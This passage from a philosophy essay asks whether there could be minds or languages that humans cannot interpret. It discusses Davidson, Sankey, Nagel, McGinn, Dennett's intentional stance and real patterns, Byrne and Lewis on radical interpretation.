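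You can make this judgement because the two of you agree about almost everything else. Davidson thought the principle of charity requires an interpreter to find similar agreement with any speaker. When some disagreement remains, the interpreter can attribute it either to the speakers' beliefs or to what they mean by their words, and nothing requires choosing one over the other. So no interpreter could establish that a people had radically different concepts. Davidson also thought that if talk of different conceptual schemes makes no sense, neither does talk of a single scheme, so he did not conclude that everyone shares one.

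Goldberg thinks that if this argument works, the argument about total failure is unnecessary, since someone who could never discover a partly alien scheme could never discover a wholly alien one. But the argument about partial failure applies only to speakers whom somebody has managed to interpret. On Davidson's view, successful interpretation always involves finding broad agreement, but that doesn't show how often interpreters would fail. After years of work, an interpreter might understand a tenth of what the Plutonians say and none of the rest. She could not tell whether they had strange concepts or strange beliefs, but she would still have failed to translate most of their language.

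### A chain of translators

Davidson considered another way a language could be untranslatable. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnian speakers can translate Plutonian, but English speakers cannot translate Plutonian. Translatability would then not be *transitive*, because it would hold between each neighbouring pair of languages but not between the first and the last.

It would carry over if every translation were complete and exact. Anyone could then translate a Plutonian sentence into Saturnian, and the result into English, without losing anything. It can fail when neighbours are able to translate most of each other's languages but not all. In the following chain, each letter stands for a subject that speakers of the language can discuss:

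| Language | Subjects |
|---|---|
| English | A, B, C, D |
| Saturnian | B, C, D, E |
| Uranian | C, D, E, F |
| Neptunian | D, E, F, G |
| Plutonian | E, F, G, H |

Each language shares three of its four subjects with the next, so neighbours can understand most of what they say to each other. English and Plutonian have no subject in common. When a Plutonian says something about E, a Neptunian can pass it on to a Uranian and a Uranian to a Saturnian, but the Saturnian cannot put it into English.

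Davidson replied that this adds nothing, because we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating. If it told us so, we would wonder whether we had translated its words correctly.

This is a reason for caution, but we could still get some evidence. Suppose that subject D is languages and translation. A Neptunian can then say that Plutonian is a language and that Neptunians understand most of it, and the others can pass this report on to an English speaker. To check that the Saturnian understands Uranian, she could send a Uranian behind a hill to count some boats, provided that counting boats falls under C or D. If the Uranian reports to the Saturnian in Uranian and the Saturnian gives her the right number in English, she has good evidence that he does. Each speaker can test the next in the same way. She has to take the Neptunian's word about Plutonian, but most people also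 take physicists' word that a page of equations means something.

Davidson has a better objection, based on holism. If a word's meaning depends on the speaker's other beliefs, the meaning of the word for "translation" may shift slightly at each link, and the report may be unreliable by the time it reaches the English speaker. But these small shifts would also make it easier for the languages at the two ends of the chain to become untranslatable into each other, so holism does not clearly help him.

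The chain leaves open whether the obstacle lies in English or in its speakers. A patient English speaker might learn from the Saturnians how to discuss E, then learn about F from the Uranians, and eventually understand Plutonian, even though no sentence of her original English would translate what she had learned. Plutonian would be beyond human understanding only if some step required a concept that no human could acquire.

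### Learning without translating

Sankey thinks that Davidson and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrongly assumed that understanding a language requires translating it. Putnam had said it was "totally incoherent" to claim that Galileo's notions were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. He thought that if we couldn't translate the words of people in other cultures, we would have to regard those people as animals making noises in response to stimuli.

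Infants have no earlier language to translate into, so nobody could learn a first language if understanding required translation. Adults who learn a second language by living among its speakers can also stop relying on their first, and bilingual people don't translate in their heads as they talk. Sankey adds that somebody must be able to understand a foreign language before anybody can translate it, so understanding cannot depend on translation. Learners can also apply the principle of charity without translating, because they can think in the new language while assuming that its speakers are mostly sensible and mostly right.

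Sankey accepts that nobody can express in English the meaning of a word that has no English equivalent, but he denies that Kuhn tried to. Kuhn meant that small groups of technical terms in one theory have no equivalent in the vocabulary of another, and English contains both vocabularies. For example, medieval physicists explained the flight of an arrow by an "impetus" within it. A historian can explain this term in English and show that nobody could define it using only the principles of Newton's mechanics.

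Sankey also argues that we can recognise a language without understanding it. Cryptographers can identify a code before they break it, and travellers can tell when people are speaking the local language without understanding a word. Archaeologists took the Linear B tablets to be writing long before anyone could read them. But these are all cases of human communication, and the observers already knew that humans talk and write. Recognising the language of a creature with no obvious resemblance to humans would be much harder, and Sankey's examples do not show that it would be possible.

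His linguist is also a human who has learned Alien. If she could do that, its speakers are interpretable even though their language is untranslatable. She could also teach her Alien words to English speakers, who might start using them in English. Sankey would not count this as translation, because English has changed. Someone who did could defend the claim that every language is translatable, but only for languages that humans can learn. Whether there are languages that humans cannot learn would remain open.

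### People who never develop past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argued that there may be aspects of reality that humans could never conceive. He regarded Davidson as an *idealist*, meaning someone who holds that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) recounts how Nagel asked readers to consider people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old and so can never conceive much that other adults can. Nagel then imagined beings whose minds surpass his own by as much as his surpasses the minds of these people, and suggested that such beings might be able to conceive things he never could.

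Suppose a person who never develops mentally past the age of nine suspects that others understand things he never will. He can express this only in general terms such as "things" and "understand", but his suspicion makes sense and is true. It would be strange if the same suspicion were meaningless when an ordinary adult had it about a superior being.

Edward notes that Nagel's claim depends on the meanings of "us" and "possibly conceivable", and that Nagel never defines "us". Edward takes the word to include only those whose mental faculties are neither dramatically better nor dramatically worse than Nagel's own. Something is possibly conceivable by a person who could learn to conceive of it with the faculties they have. For example, a person who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but could learn to after being shown some. A person whose faculties improved dramatically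 would no longer be one of "us". So even if Nagel is right that some things are inconceivable to us, a person alive today might one day conceive of them after such an improvement.

Edward mainly objects that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding but never addresses Davidson's appeal to Tarski, which was his reason for giving up that view. He compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. The criticism is fair, but if the appeal to Tarski fails, as Sankey's objections suggest, we have no reason to give up the natural view.

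Nagel's example supports the possibility of a mind that is partly beyond us, but it gives little reason to believe in one that is wholly beyond us. People who never develop past a mental age of nine share a language with other adults and understand much of what they say, so by analogy we might expect to understand some of what a superior being says.

### Martians who speak English

Timothy Williamson developed a similar case in 1987, which Mantykoski (2006) describes in *Untranslatable Languages*. Williamson started from cats, which can probably think some simple thoughts but could never think about complex numbers. Martians might be as far beyond us as we are beyond cats. They could speak fluent English and tell us that only their more childish expressions had English equivalents. They could translate all our sentences while we could translate only a few of theirs, an asymmetry of the kind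 Davidson set aside.

Mantykoski defends Davidson by distinguishing intelligence from rationality. Intelligence comes in degrees, but on Davidson's view a creature either has a language and is rational, or has no language and so no thoughts. Martians, like humans and unlike cats, have a language and are rational, so they could introduce their difficult words into English, just as physicists have introduced theirs. Most or even all humans might never understand these words, but Mantykoski regards this as a practical limitation that doesn't interest philosophers.

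Mantykoski treats a human inability to grasp the Martians' concepts as a practical limit, which is hard to accept. Mantykoski admits that some people may be biologically unable to grasp the concepts in a research article on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. But if all humans, however much time and teaching they had, were unable to grasp the Martians' concepts, that would normally count as a limit in principle. Calling the limit practical defends Davidson's conclusion about language but makes that conclusion much less relevant to whether humans could understand every mind.

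He also considers whether the Martians might have a "superlanguage", as different from human language as human language is from a cat's meowing. He says that Davidson could deny that it is a language at all, because it would have nothing to do with truth. That may be correct about the word "language", but if the Martians used their superlanguage to design spacecraft, it would be perverse to conclude that they were not thinking.

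### Translating without understanding

Mantykoski's reply implies that people could have a correct translation and still not understand it. Edward gives an example in *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*. A child who plays chess can follow an explanation of how to force checkmate in two moves. The explanation of how to force it in four uses no unfamiliar words but is too long for the child to follow. Similarly, every truth that superior beings can state might be translatable into English, even if no human could understand some of the translations. Davidson could therefore say that all truths are translatable without being an idealist in Nagel's sense.

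The same distinction helps with a remark by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Wittgenstein had just been discussing travellers who master the language of a strange country and still do not understand its people. Read in that context, the remark suggests that a translator might render the lion's words correctly and still not see why he said them, because lions live so differently from us. The lion would probably not be completely strange to us, though, since nobody would be puzzled if he said he was hungry while looking at an antelope.

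### Can we think about a scheme we could not understand?

The philosopher Colin McGinn agrees with Davidson that talk of radically alien conceptual schemes makes no sense to us, but he accepts that such schemes might exist. He argues in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme* that to think about someone's concept of red, we must know what it is a concept of, so we must have the concept of red ourselves. If we can think about another creature's concepts in this way, we share them, and they are not alien. If we cannot, we may be able to point at the creature and say "his conceptual scheme", but we don't know what we are talking about. An alien body is different, because we could see and describe it without having one like it.

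McGinn seems right that we could not know in detail what it is like to think with concepts we lack. But we can describe concepts that we neither share nor can point to. The English speaker in the chain can think of "the concepts that Plutonians use when they talk about subjects I cannot discuss". She learns very little about the concepts from this description, but it can still be true or false, and reports from the Neptunians could give her evidence for it. McGinn himself compares alien schemes to causal necessity as the philosopher David Hume understood it, which we may be able to refer to without knowing what it is. If we can refer to alien schemes, we can ask whether any exist.

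### From "no evidence" to "no such language"

Davidson's argument was meant to show that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. Even if that is true, others might still have them. Goldberg explains that Davidson ruled this out with his claim about the fully informed interpreter, which implies that for every language, some interpreter would be able to translate it. But that interpreter might be a Neptunian, so Davidson has not shown that humans could translate every language.

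The weaker claim, that humans could never recognise an untranslatable language, also fails as a general rule. The people who never develop past the age of nine can tell that other adults are saying things they cannot follow. The English speaker can have good evidence that Plutonian is a language even though she cannot translate any of it. The claim is more plausible for a language that shares nothing with any human language and whose speakers have no neighbours who could confirm that it is a language. Humans might hear such a language for centuries without realising that it was one. They would have to judge from the creatures' behaviour alone whether the creatures had thoughts.

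## Does Dennett's intentional stance allow for minds that humans cannot detect?

Like Davidson, Dennett held that a creature has beliefs if an interpretation of it in terms of beliefs succeeds, but he did not require the creature to speak. Someone only has to be able to predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. Dennett also argued that a pattern in behaviour can be real before anyone has noticed it, and perhaps even if no human ever could. His view may therefore allow for minds that humans cannot detect, although his test seems to exclude them, because nobody can make predictions from beliefs that nobody can attribute.

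### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways a player might predict a chess computer's next move. The player could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of physics to work out what the current in every circuit will do, which is possible in principle but requires far too much calculation. A player who knew the program could take the *design stance* and follow its instructions, assuming that the machine works as its makers intended. If the program is also too complicated, the player can take the *intentional stance* and ask which move would be best for a machine that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. This takes much less work, but it gives the wrong answer if a weakness in the program leads to a bad move.

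In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explained how to take the intentional stance towards anything. The predictor assumes that the thing is a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given where it has been and what it could perceive there. The predictor then works out what it ought to want, beginning with survival, food and the absence of pain, and expects it to do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. Like Davidson's interpreter, the predictor assumes that most of the agent's beliefs are true.

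Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, however it works inside. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, recounts Dennett's example of two robots that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally runs a very different program. The intentional stance is equally good at predicting the behaviour of all three, so Dennett holds that they have the same beliefs. On this view, examining a creature's insides could not reveal a mind that made no difference to its behaviour.

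The test may look too easy to pass. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett replied that we learn nothing new about the lectern's behaviour this way. But he was willing to grant a thermostat a handful of beliefs, and many readers think he was wrong to. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we should use the concepts of belief and desire only where they unify otherwise unrelated episodes. A thermostat only ever switches a boiler on and off, but a mouse might run from a cat, freeze or hide, and its desire to avoid the cat connects all three.

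### What the Martians miss

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different difficulty. Suppose Martians are good enough at physics to predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict humans, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. It would then seem that humans are believers only from the point of view of creatures too limited to do the physics.

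Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have moved and spoken in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, with just about the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see that these physically different events are all ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a pattern in the world.

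Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone, and her side of the conversation reveals that the caller will be home within the hour, with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every stage of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human knows almost none of this, so the human's successful prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

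Dennett noticed that a Martian who competes with a human is already treating the human as a believer. He concluded that the Martians might overlook human minds but could not lack the idea of a mind, because creatures that observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves. They could therefore correct their mistake. The example still shows that an observer could know everything a creature was going to do without realising that it had a mind, and humans might make the same mistake about something else.

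### Measuring a pattern in bits

What does it mean for a pattern to be real if observers cannot see it? Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, began with a much simpler case than a mind. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row had ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which made five black squares. His program then changed some of the dots at random.

Someone sending one of these frames to a friend can always send the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. They can also send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description much shorter than itself.

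Dennett did not work out the totals, but they are easy to calculate. If 1% of the dots are wrong, there are 9 exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Listing the exceptions therefore takes 90 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more.

If 25% of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, far more than sending the whole frame. The two friends can still save some bits by agreeing in advance on a numbered catalogue of all the ways 225 errors could fall among 900 dots. The sender then needs to give only the rule and the number of the right arrangement, which takes about 730 bits. With 50% errors, the catalogue is so long that the number alone takes about 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

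| Dots that break the rule | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 | about 70 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | about 420 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | about 730 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | about 900 |

These figures don't include the bits needed to state the rule. The pattern counts as real only if stating the rule takes fewer bits than using it saves. With 25% errors, for example, the rule must take fewer than about 170 bits.

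People can see the squares even with 25% errors, because human vision is good at picking out edges. They would do much worse if the same data arrived in another form. Dennett suggested dividing the dots into groups of four and replacing each group with one of sixteen symbols. Since groups of four do not line up with blocks of ten, even a frame with only 10% errors would look like a meaningless string to an observer who didn't know the rule, although the short description would still exist. Dennett concluded that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that are invisible to humans.

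### Patterns humans might never find

Dennett's own frames contain a more extreme example. He made the frame with 50% errors using a computer's random-number generator, which is a short program that produces digits with no obvious order. Anyone who knew the program could describe a very long series of those digits in a few lines, but the series would look random to everyone else.

People cannot rule out undetected patterns by searching for them and failing. Mathematicians have proved that no method can decide, for every series, whether it has a description shorter than those already found. So on Dennett's account, humans might never be able to show that they had found all the real patterns around them.

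Most patterns are not minds. A hidden mind would have to be a pattern that the intentional stance could pick out. Dennett's example comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, comes on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off or stays off. This simple rule produces shapes that travel across the grid and shapes that destroy other shapes. Someone could build a working computer from them, and therefore a chess player. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy glow from far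 enough away to see all of it.

Someone who looked at this glow without suspecting what it was would probably learn nothing. If they guessed that it was playing chess and worked out which shapes stood for which moves, they could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. So a chess player could be in plain view without anyone recognising it. But humans could recognise this one if they had the right idea, so it would still be detectable in principle.

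A pattern that humans could not discover even in principle is harder to find. A person with unlimited time and paper could run every possible program, a few steps at a time, and would eventually find any short one that reproduced the data. But they might still not realise that the program described an agent's beliefs and desires, just as the Martians could predict the stockbroker perfectly without noticing that he wanted to buy shares.

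A mind would be hidden from humans in principle, then, only if they could not recognise it as a mind even after finding the pattern. This might happen if no human could grasp the contents of its beliefs, although Dennett doubted that human thought has permanent limits of that kind. It might also happen if the creature were rational in a way that humans could not recognise.

### Rational by whose standards?

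Dennett calls anything that the intentional stance works on an *intentional system*. In 1971 he held that something is an intentional system only relative to the methods someone is using to predict it. Taken literally, this rules out undetectable minds, because a creature that nobody could take the stance towards would not be an intentional system for anybody. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he rejected this reading but admitted that he had sometimes invited it. He said that people can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would work if they did is an objective fact.

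That fact still depends on what counts as rational. To take the stance, a predictor attributes the beliefs and desires that a creature *ought* to have, and Stich points out that no existing theory specifies what those are. Dennett hoped for a general theory of rationality but described it as in its infancy, so for now predictors have to rely on their own common sense. If common sense is the final standard, a creature is rational only when humans find its behaviour reasonable, so no mind could behave in ways that humans are unable to find reasonable.

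Some of Dennett's remarks fit this reading. He considered marvellous, invulnerable beings that had no use for communicating, predicting or observing, and said he could not see what would lead us to call them intelligent. More recently, *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* interprets his idea in a partly Kantian way, on which the everyday picture of the world represents a structure in sensory data. On that interpretation, a mind that left no trace in human experience would not appear in the everyday human picture, though it might appear in some other creature's.

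But Dennett thought that the intentional stance relies on very little that is peculiar to humans. In *Intentional Systems*, he imagined visitors to a distant planet whose inhabitants are as unlike humans as possible. The inhabitants might sense cosmic rays, and they might not eat, sleep or run. If natural selection has shaped them, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Once the visitors work out what is dangerous and what is useful to such creatures, they can start attributing beliefs and desires to them. To do this, the visitors need only the ideas of rationality, perception and action.

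This is a good reason to doubt that an evolved creature could be *completely* uninterpretable, since humans could expect to learn at least what it feared and needed. It is less useful for working out the creature's other thoughts, because knowing what keeps a physicist alive tells us hardly anything about what she thinks about quarks. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a creature whose goals came from something other than natural selection.

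A standard that humans invented can apply to cases humans can't check. Humans came up with the idea of a prime number, but some primes are too large for anyone to write down. If rationality is mainly having consistent beliefs and choosing effective means to one's ends, some creatures might be rational without any human being able to tell. Dennett expected the theory of rationality to be closely related to logic, decision theory and game theory, which suggests that he would have accepted this. But if rationality is just whatever people find sensible, it can't extend beyond human judgement. Dennett's view therefore allows minds hidden from humans only if the theory of rationality he hoped for is possible.

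### Minds everywhere?

If undiscovered interpretations count, Dennett needs a way to rule out contrived ones, or minds might be far too common. For example, someone could pair each drip from a leaking tap with a move in a chess game and claim that the tap plays chess. Dennett can reply that the list of pairings would be as long as the game itself, so the interpretation would not make the description any shorter. Millhouse (2021) builds this requirement into the definition of a real pattern, proposing that something is a good instance of a pattern only if a short program can carry out the interpretation. This would exclude the tap, but no human has to know the program, so an undetected mind could still qualify.

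McAllister describes a related problem in the philosophy of science. Data contain many patterns, and if the world contains fairly few phenomena, scientists need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of them. Similarly, a pattern in a creature's behaviour might let us describe that behaviour more briefly but have little to do with what the creature believes. So finding that its behaviour is compressible would fall far short of showing that it had a mind.

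### Dennett's realism and Davidson's

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared five views about whether beliefs are real. At one end, Fodor thought that a belief is a structure in the brain. At the other, Paul Churchland thought that there are no beliefs and that neuroscience would eventually replace talk of them. Davidson and Dennett were in the middle. Both thought that beliefs are real because there is a real pattern in what people do, though Dennett called his own realism "mild" and Davidson's "regular strength". Richard Rorty was close to Churchland and thought that this pattern is only in the eye of the beholder.

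Davidson and Dennett differed about cases where two interpretations of a person fit the evidence equally well. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius, where different numbers describe the same temperature, so he saw no real disagreement between the interpretations. Dennett thought that two good interpretations could lead to different predictions about what would happen next.

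Dennett first explained this with the dots. Jones bets on the colour of the next dot using the rule about black and white blocks, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise. He makes fewer mistakes, but his method takes much longer, so he places fewer bets. Both can get rich, and Dennett saw no reason to say that only one of them had found a real pattern.

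He then supposed that Brown and Jones were interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count this as one of the errors he was expecting, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether Ella will order steak or lobster, even though it may seem obvious that Brown understood her better. Dennett thought that if both have equally good records over the long run, there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

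The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that the optimal pattern is unique, apart from some cases of zero probability, but does not try to say what this means for Dennett. The proof may do very little to decide between Brown and Jones, because each accepts errors in return for an easier method, so neither claims to have the optimal pattern.

If Dennett is right, a creature that humans interpret successfully could still have other beliefs that they cannot detect. Humans might find one good pattern in its behaviour and dismiss the rest as noise, while another observer finds a second pattern in that noise and attributes different beliefs. Davidson's comparison with temperature rules this out. In *True Believers*, Dennett called the possibility of radically different interpretations negligible in practice for humans. He compared it to the chance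 of deciphering a coded message in two unrelated ways, which shrinks as the message gets longer.

### Is mild realism stable?

Before *Real Patterns*, Dennett had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Stich, responding to this earlier work, complained that Dennett had an exasperating tendency to make bold claims and then seem to take them back. If beliefs were only fictions that predictors use, nothing would have beliefs until someone used them to predict its behavior. *Real Patterns* avoids this problem, because a pattern can exist before anyone uses it. Dennett came to regret letting others call him an instrumentalist, meaning someone who treats beliefs as mere tools for prediction. Millhouse still finds it unclear how far the theory of real patterns commits Dennett to realism.

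Bourke (2015), in *Persons, Virtual Persons, and Radical Interpretation*, thinks Dennett's mild realism is unstable. If beliefs are only somewhat real, he argues, there must be something ultimately real to compare them with. Dennett would then be relying on a contrast between reality itself and our ways of describing it, which Davidson attacked in his essay on conceptual schemes. Bourke prefers Davidson's view, on which beliefs are as real as anything else.

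This is a good objection to the word "mild", but it is less damaging to the theory. In some of Dennett's frames, the rule about black and white blocks holds for only three quarters of the dots, but it is true that it holds for that many, so a pattern can be rough without being only half real. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) conceded that the label had been at least a tactical mistake and declined to choose another.

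The philosopher John Haugeland saw a tension between two of Dennett's definitions of a pattern. Dennett sometimes defined a pattern as something an observer could recognise, and sometimes as something in the data that does not depend on any particular observer's abilities. Dennett replied that the two definitions agree, because any non-random series contains a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer had to be "the whole universe considered as a potential observer". By recognition, he meant only responding differently to different things.

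This reply gives Dennett's view more room for minds that humans cannot detect, but it also weakens the connection between having a mind and being interpretable. Davidson's fully informed interpreter would understand what Kurt meant by "Es regnet", whereas an observer that merely responds differently to different patterns need not understand anything. Robert Brandom, whose work Roden discusses in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, objects that only a thinker can interpret, so a theory that explains thought by interpretation must also say what counts as an interpreter.

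## If minds must be interpretable, who must be able to interpret them?

Davidson's interpreter was "fully informed", and Dennett's most generous observer was the whole universe. Neither description settles whether a human must be able to do the interpreting. Yet that decides whether their views rule out radical aliens, the beings that no human could interpret even in principle. There are at least four ways to fill the gap:

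| To have thoughts, a creature must be interpretable by | Would this rule out radical aliens? |
|---|---|
| some human who actually lives at some time | Yes |
| some human there could be | Yes |
| some finite interpreter there could be, human or not | No |
| an ideal interpreter who knows all the facts | No |

A reading that requires a human interpreter excludes radical aliens by definition, so anyone who relies on it has to show that minds need human interpreters. Readings that allow other interpreters are easier to believe, but they are compatible with a creature that only its fellow aliens could understand.

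### Actual and possible humans

It would be absurd if whether a creature has thoughts depended on which humans happen to exist. Yet if thoughts required an actual human interpreter, a creature whose signals only someone with the gifts of Michael Ventris, the decipherer of Linear B, could understand would have thoughts only because Ventris survived childhood. Davidson did not hold that view. He came closest in 1992, when he argued that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable "without actually being interpreted". Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, calls this conclusion extraordinary. It seems to follow that if nobody ever overheard Byrne say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant by it. Even on Davidson's argument, though, the interpreter need not be human.

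A more plausible requirement is that some *possible* human could interpret the creature. Byrne thinks Davidson and Dennett mean something like this, since he describes their ideal interpreter as an idealised human being. Dennett's interpreter works out what someone believes in the ordinary way, but with perfect eyesight, unlimited concentration and no mistakes. Davidson's is more like an anthropologist in a completely unfamiliar land. Byrne thinks both interpreters would miss things.

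He imagines you walking alone through a forest when you glimpse a rabbit in some tall grass. You show no sign of seeing it, and you forget it by the end of the walk. Someone who filmed your every movement would have no reason to think you believed a rabbit was there. But you did believe it, because if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have told him. To discover that belief, an interpreter would need to know what you would have done in countless situations that never arose, and neither ordinary people nor anthropologists know that.

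In Byrne's stranger cases, a believer might give off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby, or be so large that observers only ever see small parts of it. Another might believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching, and lose that belief as soon as somebody watches. Byrne grants that these cases threaten only Dennett's interpreter, who has to observe the creature. Davidson's interpreter could work from a written record.

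These examples show that a creature can have beliefs an idealised human would miss, but they do not describe a radical alien. Most of the walker's beliefs are easy to discover. The creature with the confusing rays is harder to interpret, but a human might still understand it by studying a recording from a safe distance.

A more direct problem is that the human reading rules out any believer whose language humans could not interpret. Byrne calls this the problem of anthropocentrism. He thinks Davidson's own essay on conceptual schemes contains material for arguing that such believers are possible, which would make the human reading false. Davidson himself seems to have disowned the reading in 1994, when he denied ever having argued that every language is open to radical interpretation. Byrne takes him to mean only that human languages happen to be, and finds this hard to reconcile with Davidson's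 other writings. If Davidson did mean this, he had no argument left against the possibility of radical aliens.

Interpretationists could make the weaker claim that a creature has every belief that an ideal human interpreter *would* attribute to it. Byrne argues that even this is false if the interpreter sees only what people actually do. Someone who reaches for a cup may secretly believe the cup is an illusion and be playing along. Even if the weaker claim is true, a creature could also have beliefs that the interpreter would not attribute to it, so the claim does not rule out minds that humans cannot interpret.

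### Interpreters who need not be human

It is also unclear why human abilities should set the limit. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, a paper on what interpretationists need an interpreter for, imagines creatures very like us but with the eyes of bees. They would see ultraviolet colours and have beliefs about them. It would be silly to deny that they have these beliefs just because we cannot see the colours, especially since we can detect ultraviolet light with instruments. The paper argues that once we let the interpreter use optics, there is no principled limit on what else the interpreter may use, and any fact might turn out to be relevant.

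In his 2011 abstract, Roden held that Davidson's argument shows at most that alien posthumans would be interpretable in principle, "not necessarily by us". On his reading, they could not be cognitive "things in themselves", a phrase he borrows from Kant, who used it for things as they are apart from how anyone could know them. But they might be intelligible only to one another.

This seems right about Davidson's argument, and it also shows how easily a mind could meet the argument's requirement. If any finite interpreter will do, the interpreter could be a twin of the creature, with the same concepts and interests and the skill to attribute beliefs. It would be surprising if a creature had thoughts that even such a twin could never identify. An interpretationist can insist that all minds are interpretable in this sense without telling us anything about which minds humans could understand.

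An interpreter who knows all the facts is even further from any human. Those facts cannot include what the creature thinks, or every thought would be interpretable by someone who had already been told it. Davidson used such an interpreter in an argument against scepticism, which Byrne reconstructs. According to the argument, even an interpreter who knew everything about the world would have to interpret a speaker as mostly agreeing with the interpreter. Since the interpreter makes no mistakes about the world, the speaker must be mostly right too. Even if the argument works, no human is omniscient, so what such an interpreter could understand does not show what humans could understand.

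Knowing the facts may not be enough either. A cup of tea is much closer to pure H2O than seawater is, yet we call seawater water and don't call tea water. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that what counts as water depends partly on human interests. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* applies the same idea to Wittgenstein's lion. If the lion's words sort things by what matters to lions, a correct interpretation has to follow the lion's interests rather than ours. Humans may be able to do that for lions, but it is less clear that they could do it for a creature whose interests they could not identify.

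### Lewis takes the interpreter away

Lewis's version of the problem does not need an interpreter. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how anybody could discover his beliefs. To dramatise the question, Lewis imagined an investigator, a "mighty knower", who has all the physical facts about Karl, including his history, the particles that compose him and how his states depend causally on one another. Those dependences determine what Karl would do in situations that never arise, so unlike a film of his movements, they could reveal a belief about a rabbit that he never mentioned. But the investigator is optional, and readers can consider Lewis's question without one.

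Lewis treats the problem rather like a set of simultaneous equations in which the unknowns are Karl's attitudes and the meanings of his sentences. The constraints come from platitudes everyone accepts about people. Karl must mostly believe and want what he ought to, given his evidence and training, and his attitudes must give him good reasons for moving as he does. His speech must generally be truthful, and what he is disposed to say must normally express what he believes. A finite set of rules must generate the meanings of his sentences. His attitudes must be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

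Lewis preferred to work out beliefs and desires before meanings, treating speech at first as one more kind of behaviour. Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis's order makes it easier to interpret creatures that don't speak. As Chalmers notes, Lewis also allows facts about inner mechanisms to bear on the interpretation, whereas Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour.

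On this account, if Karl's physical states satisfy the constraints, he has the beliefs, even if no human or alien could ever work out what they are. The four readings in the table therefore no longer apply, and neither does the argument that an uninterpretable mind is impossible because nobody could interpret it.

Lewis's constraints still depend on human standards, though. When he says that Karl should believe what he ought to, he means what Karl ought to believe by our standards. (He anticipates the complaint that this is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold.) In his refined version, a single way of learning from evidence should lead us from our experience to roughly our beliefs, and Karl from his to roughly his. A common stock of basic values should also underlie his desires and ours. This leaves Karl free to like raw eel or to generalise too hastily.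 But a creature that responded to evidence in a way no human would recognise as learning could hardly satisfy the constraint, even approximately. Lewis claims only that nearly every case "within the limits of human possibility" should have a solution.

On Lewis's view, a creature that reasons much as we do, but about matters no human could grasp, might have beliefs and still be a radical alien. A creature that reasons in no way we could recognise would have no beliefs, because the word "belief" belongs to a theory that does not fit the creature. It might still have other states that guided its behaviour just as well, so Lewis's theory would imply that it had no beliefs or desires, but not that it had no mind.

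The postscripts that Lewis (1983) added to "Radical Interpretation" loosen the theory. In a footnote, he admits that his assumption that our languages can describe the complex shapes and tunes Karl may have in mind "may well be false". If they can't, some of Karl's attitudes have contents that no sentence of ours expresses, and Karl may well be human. Chalmers would accept such contents and invent new notation for them.

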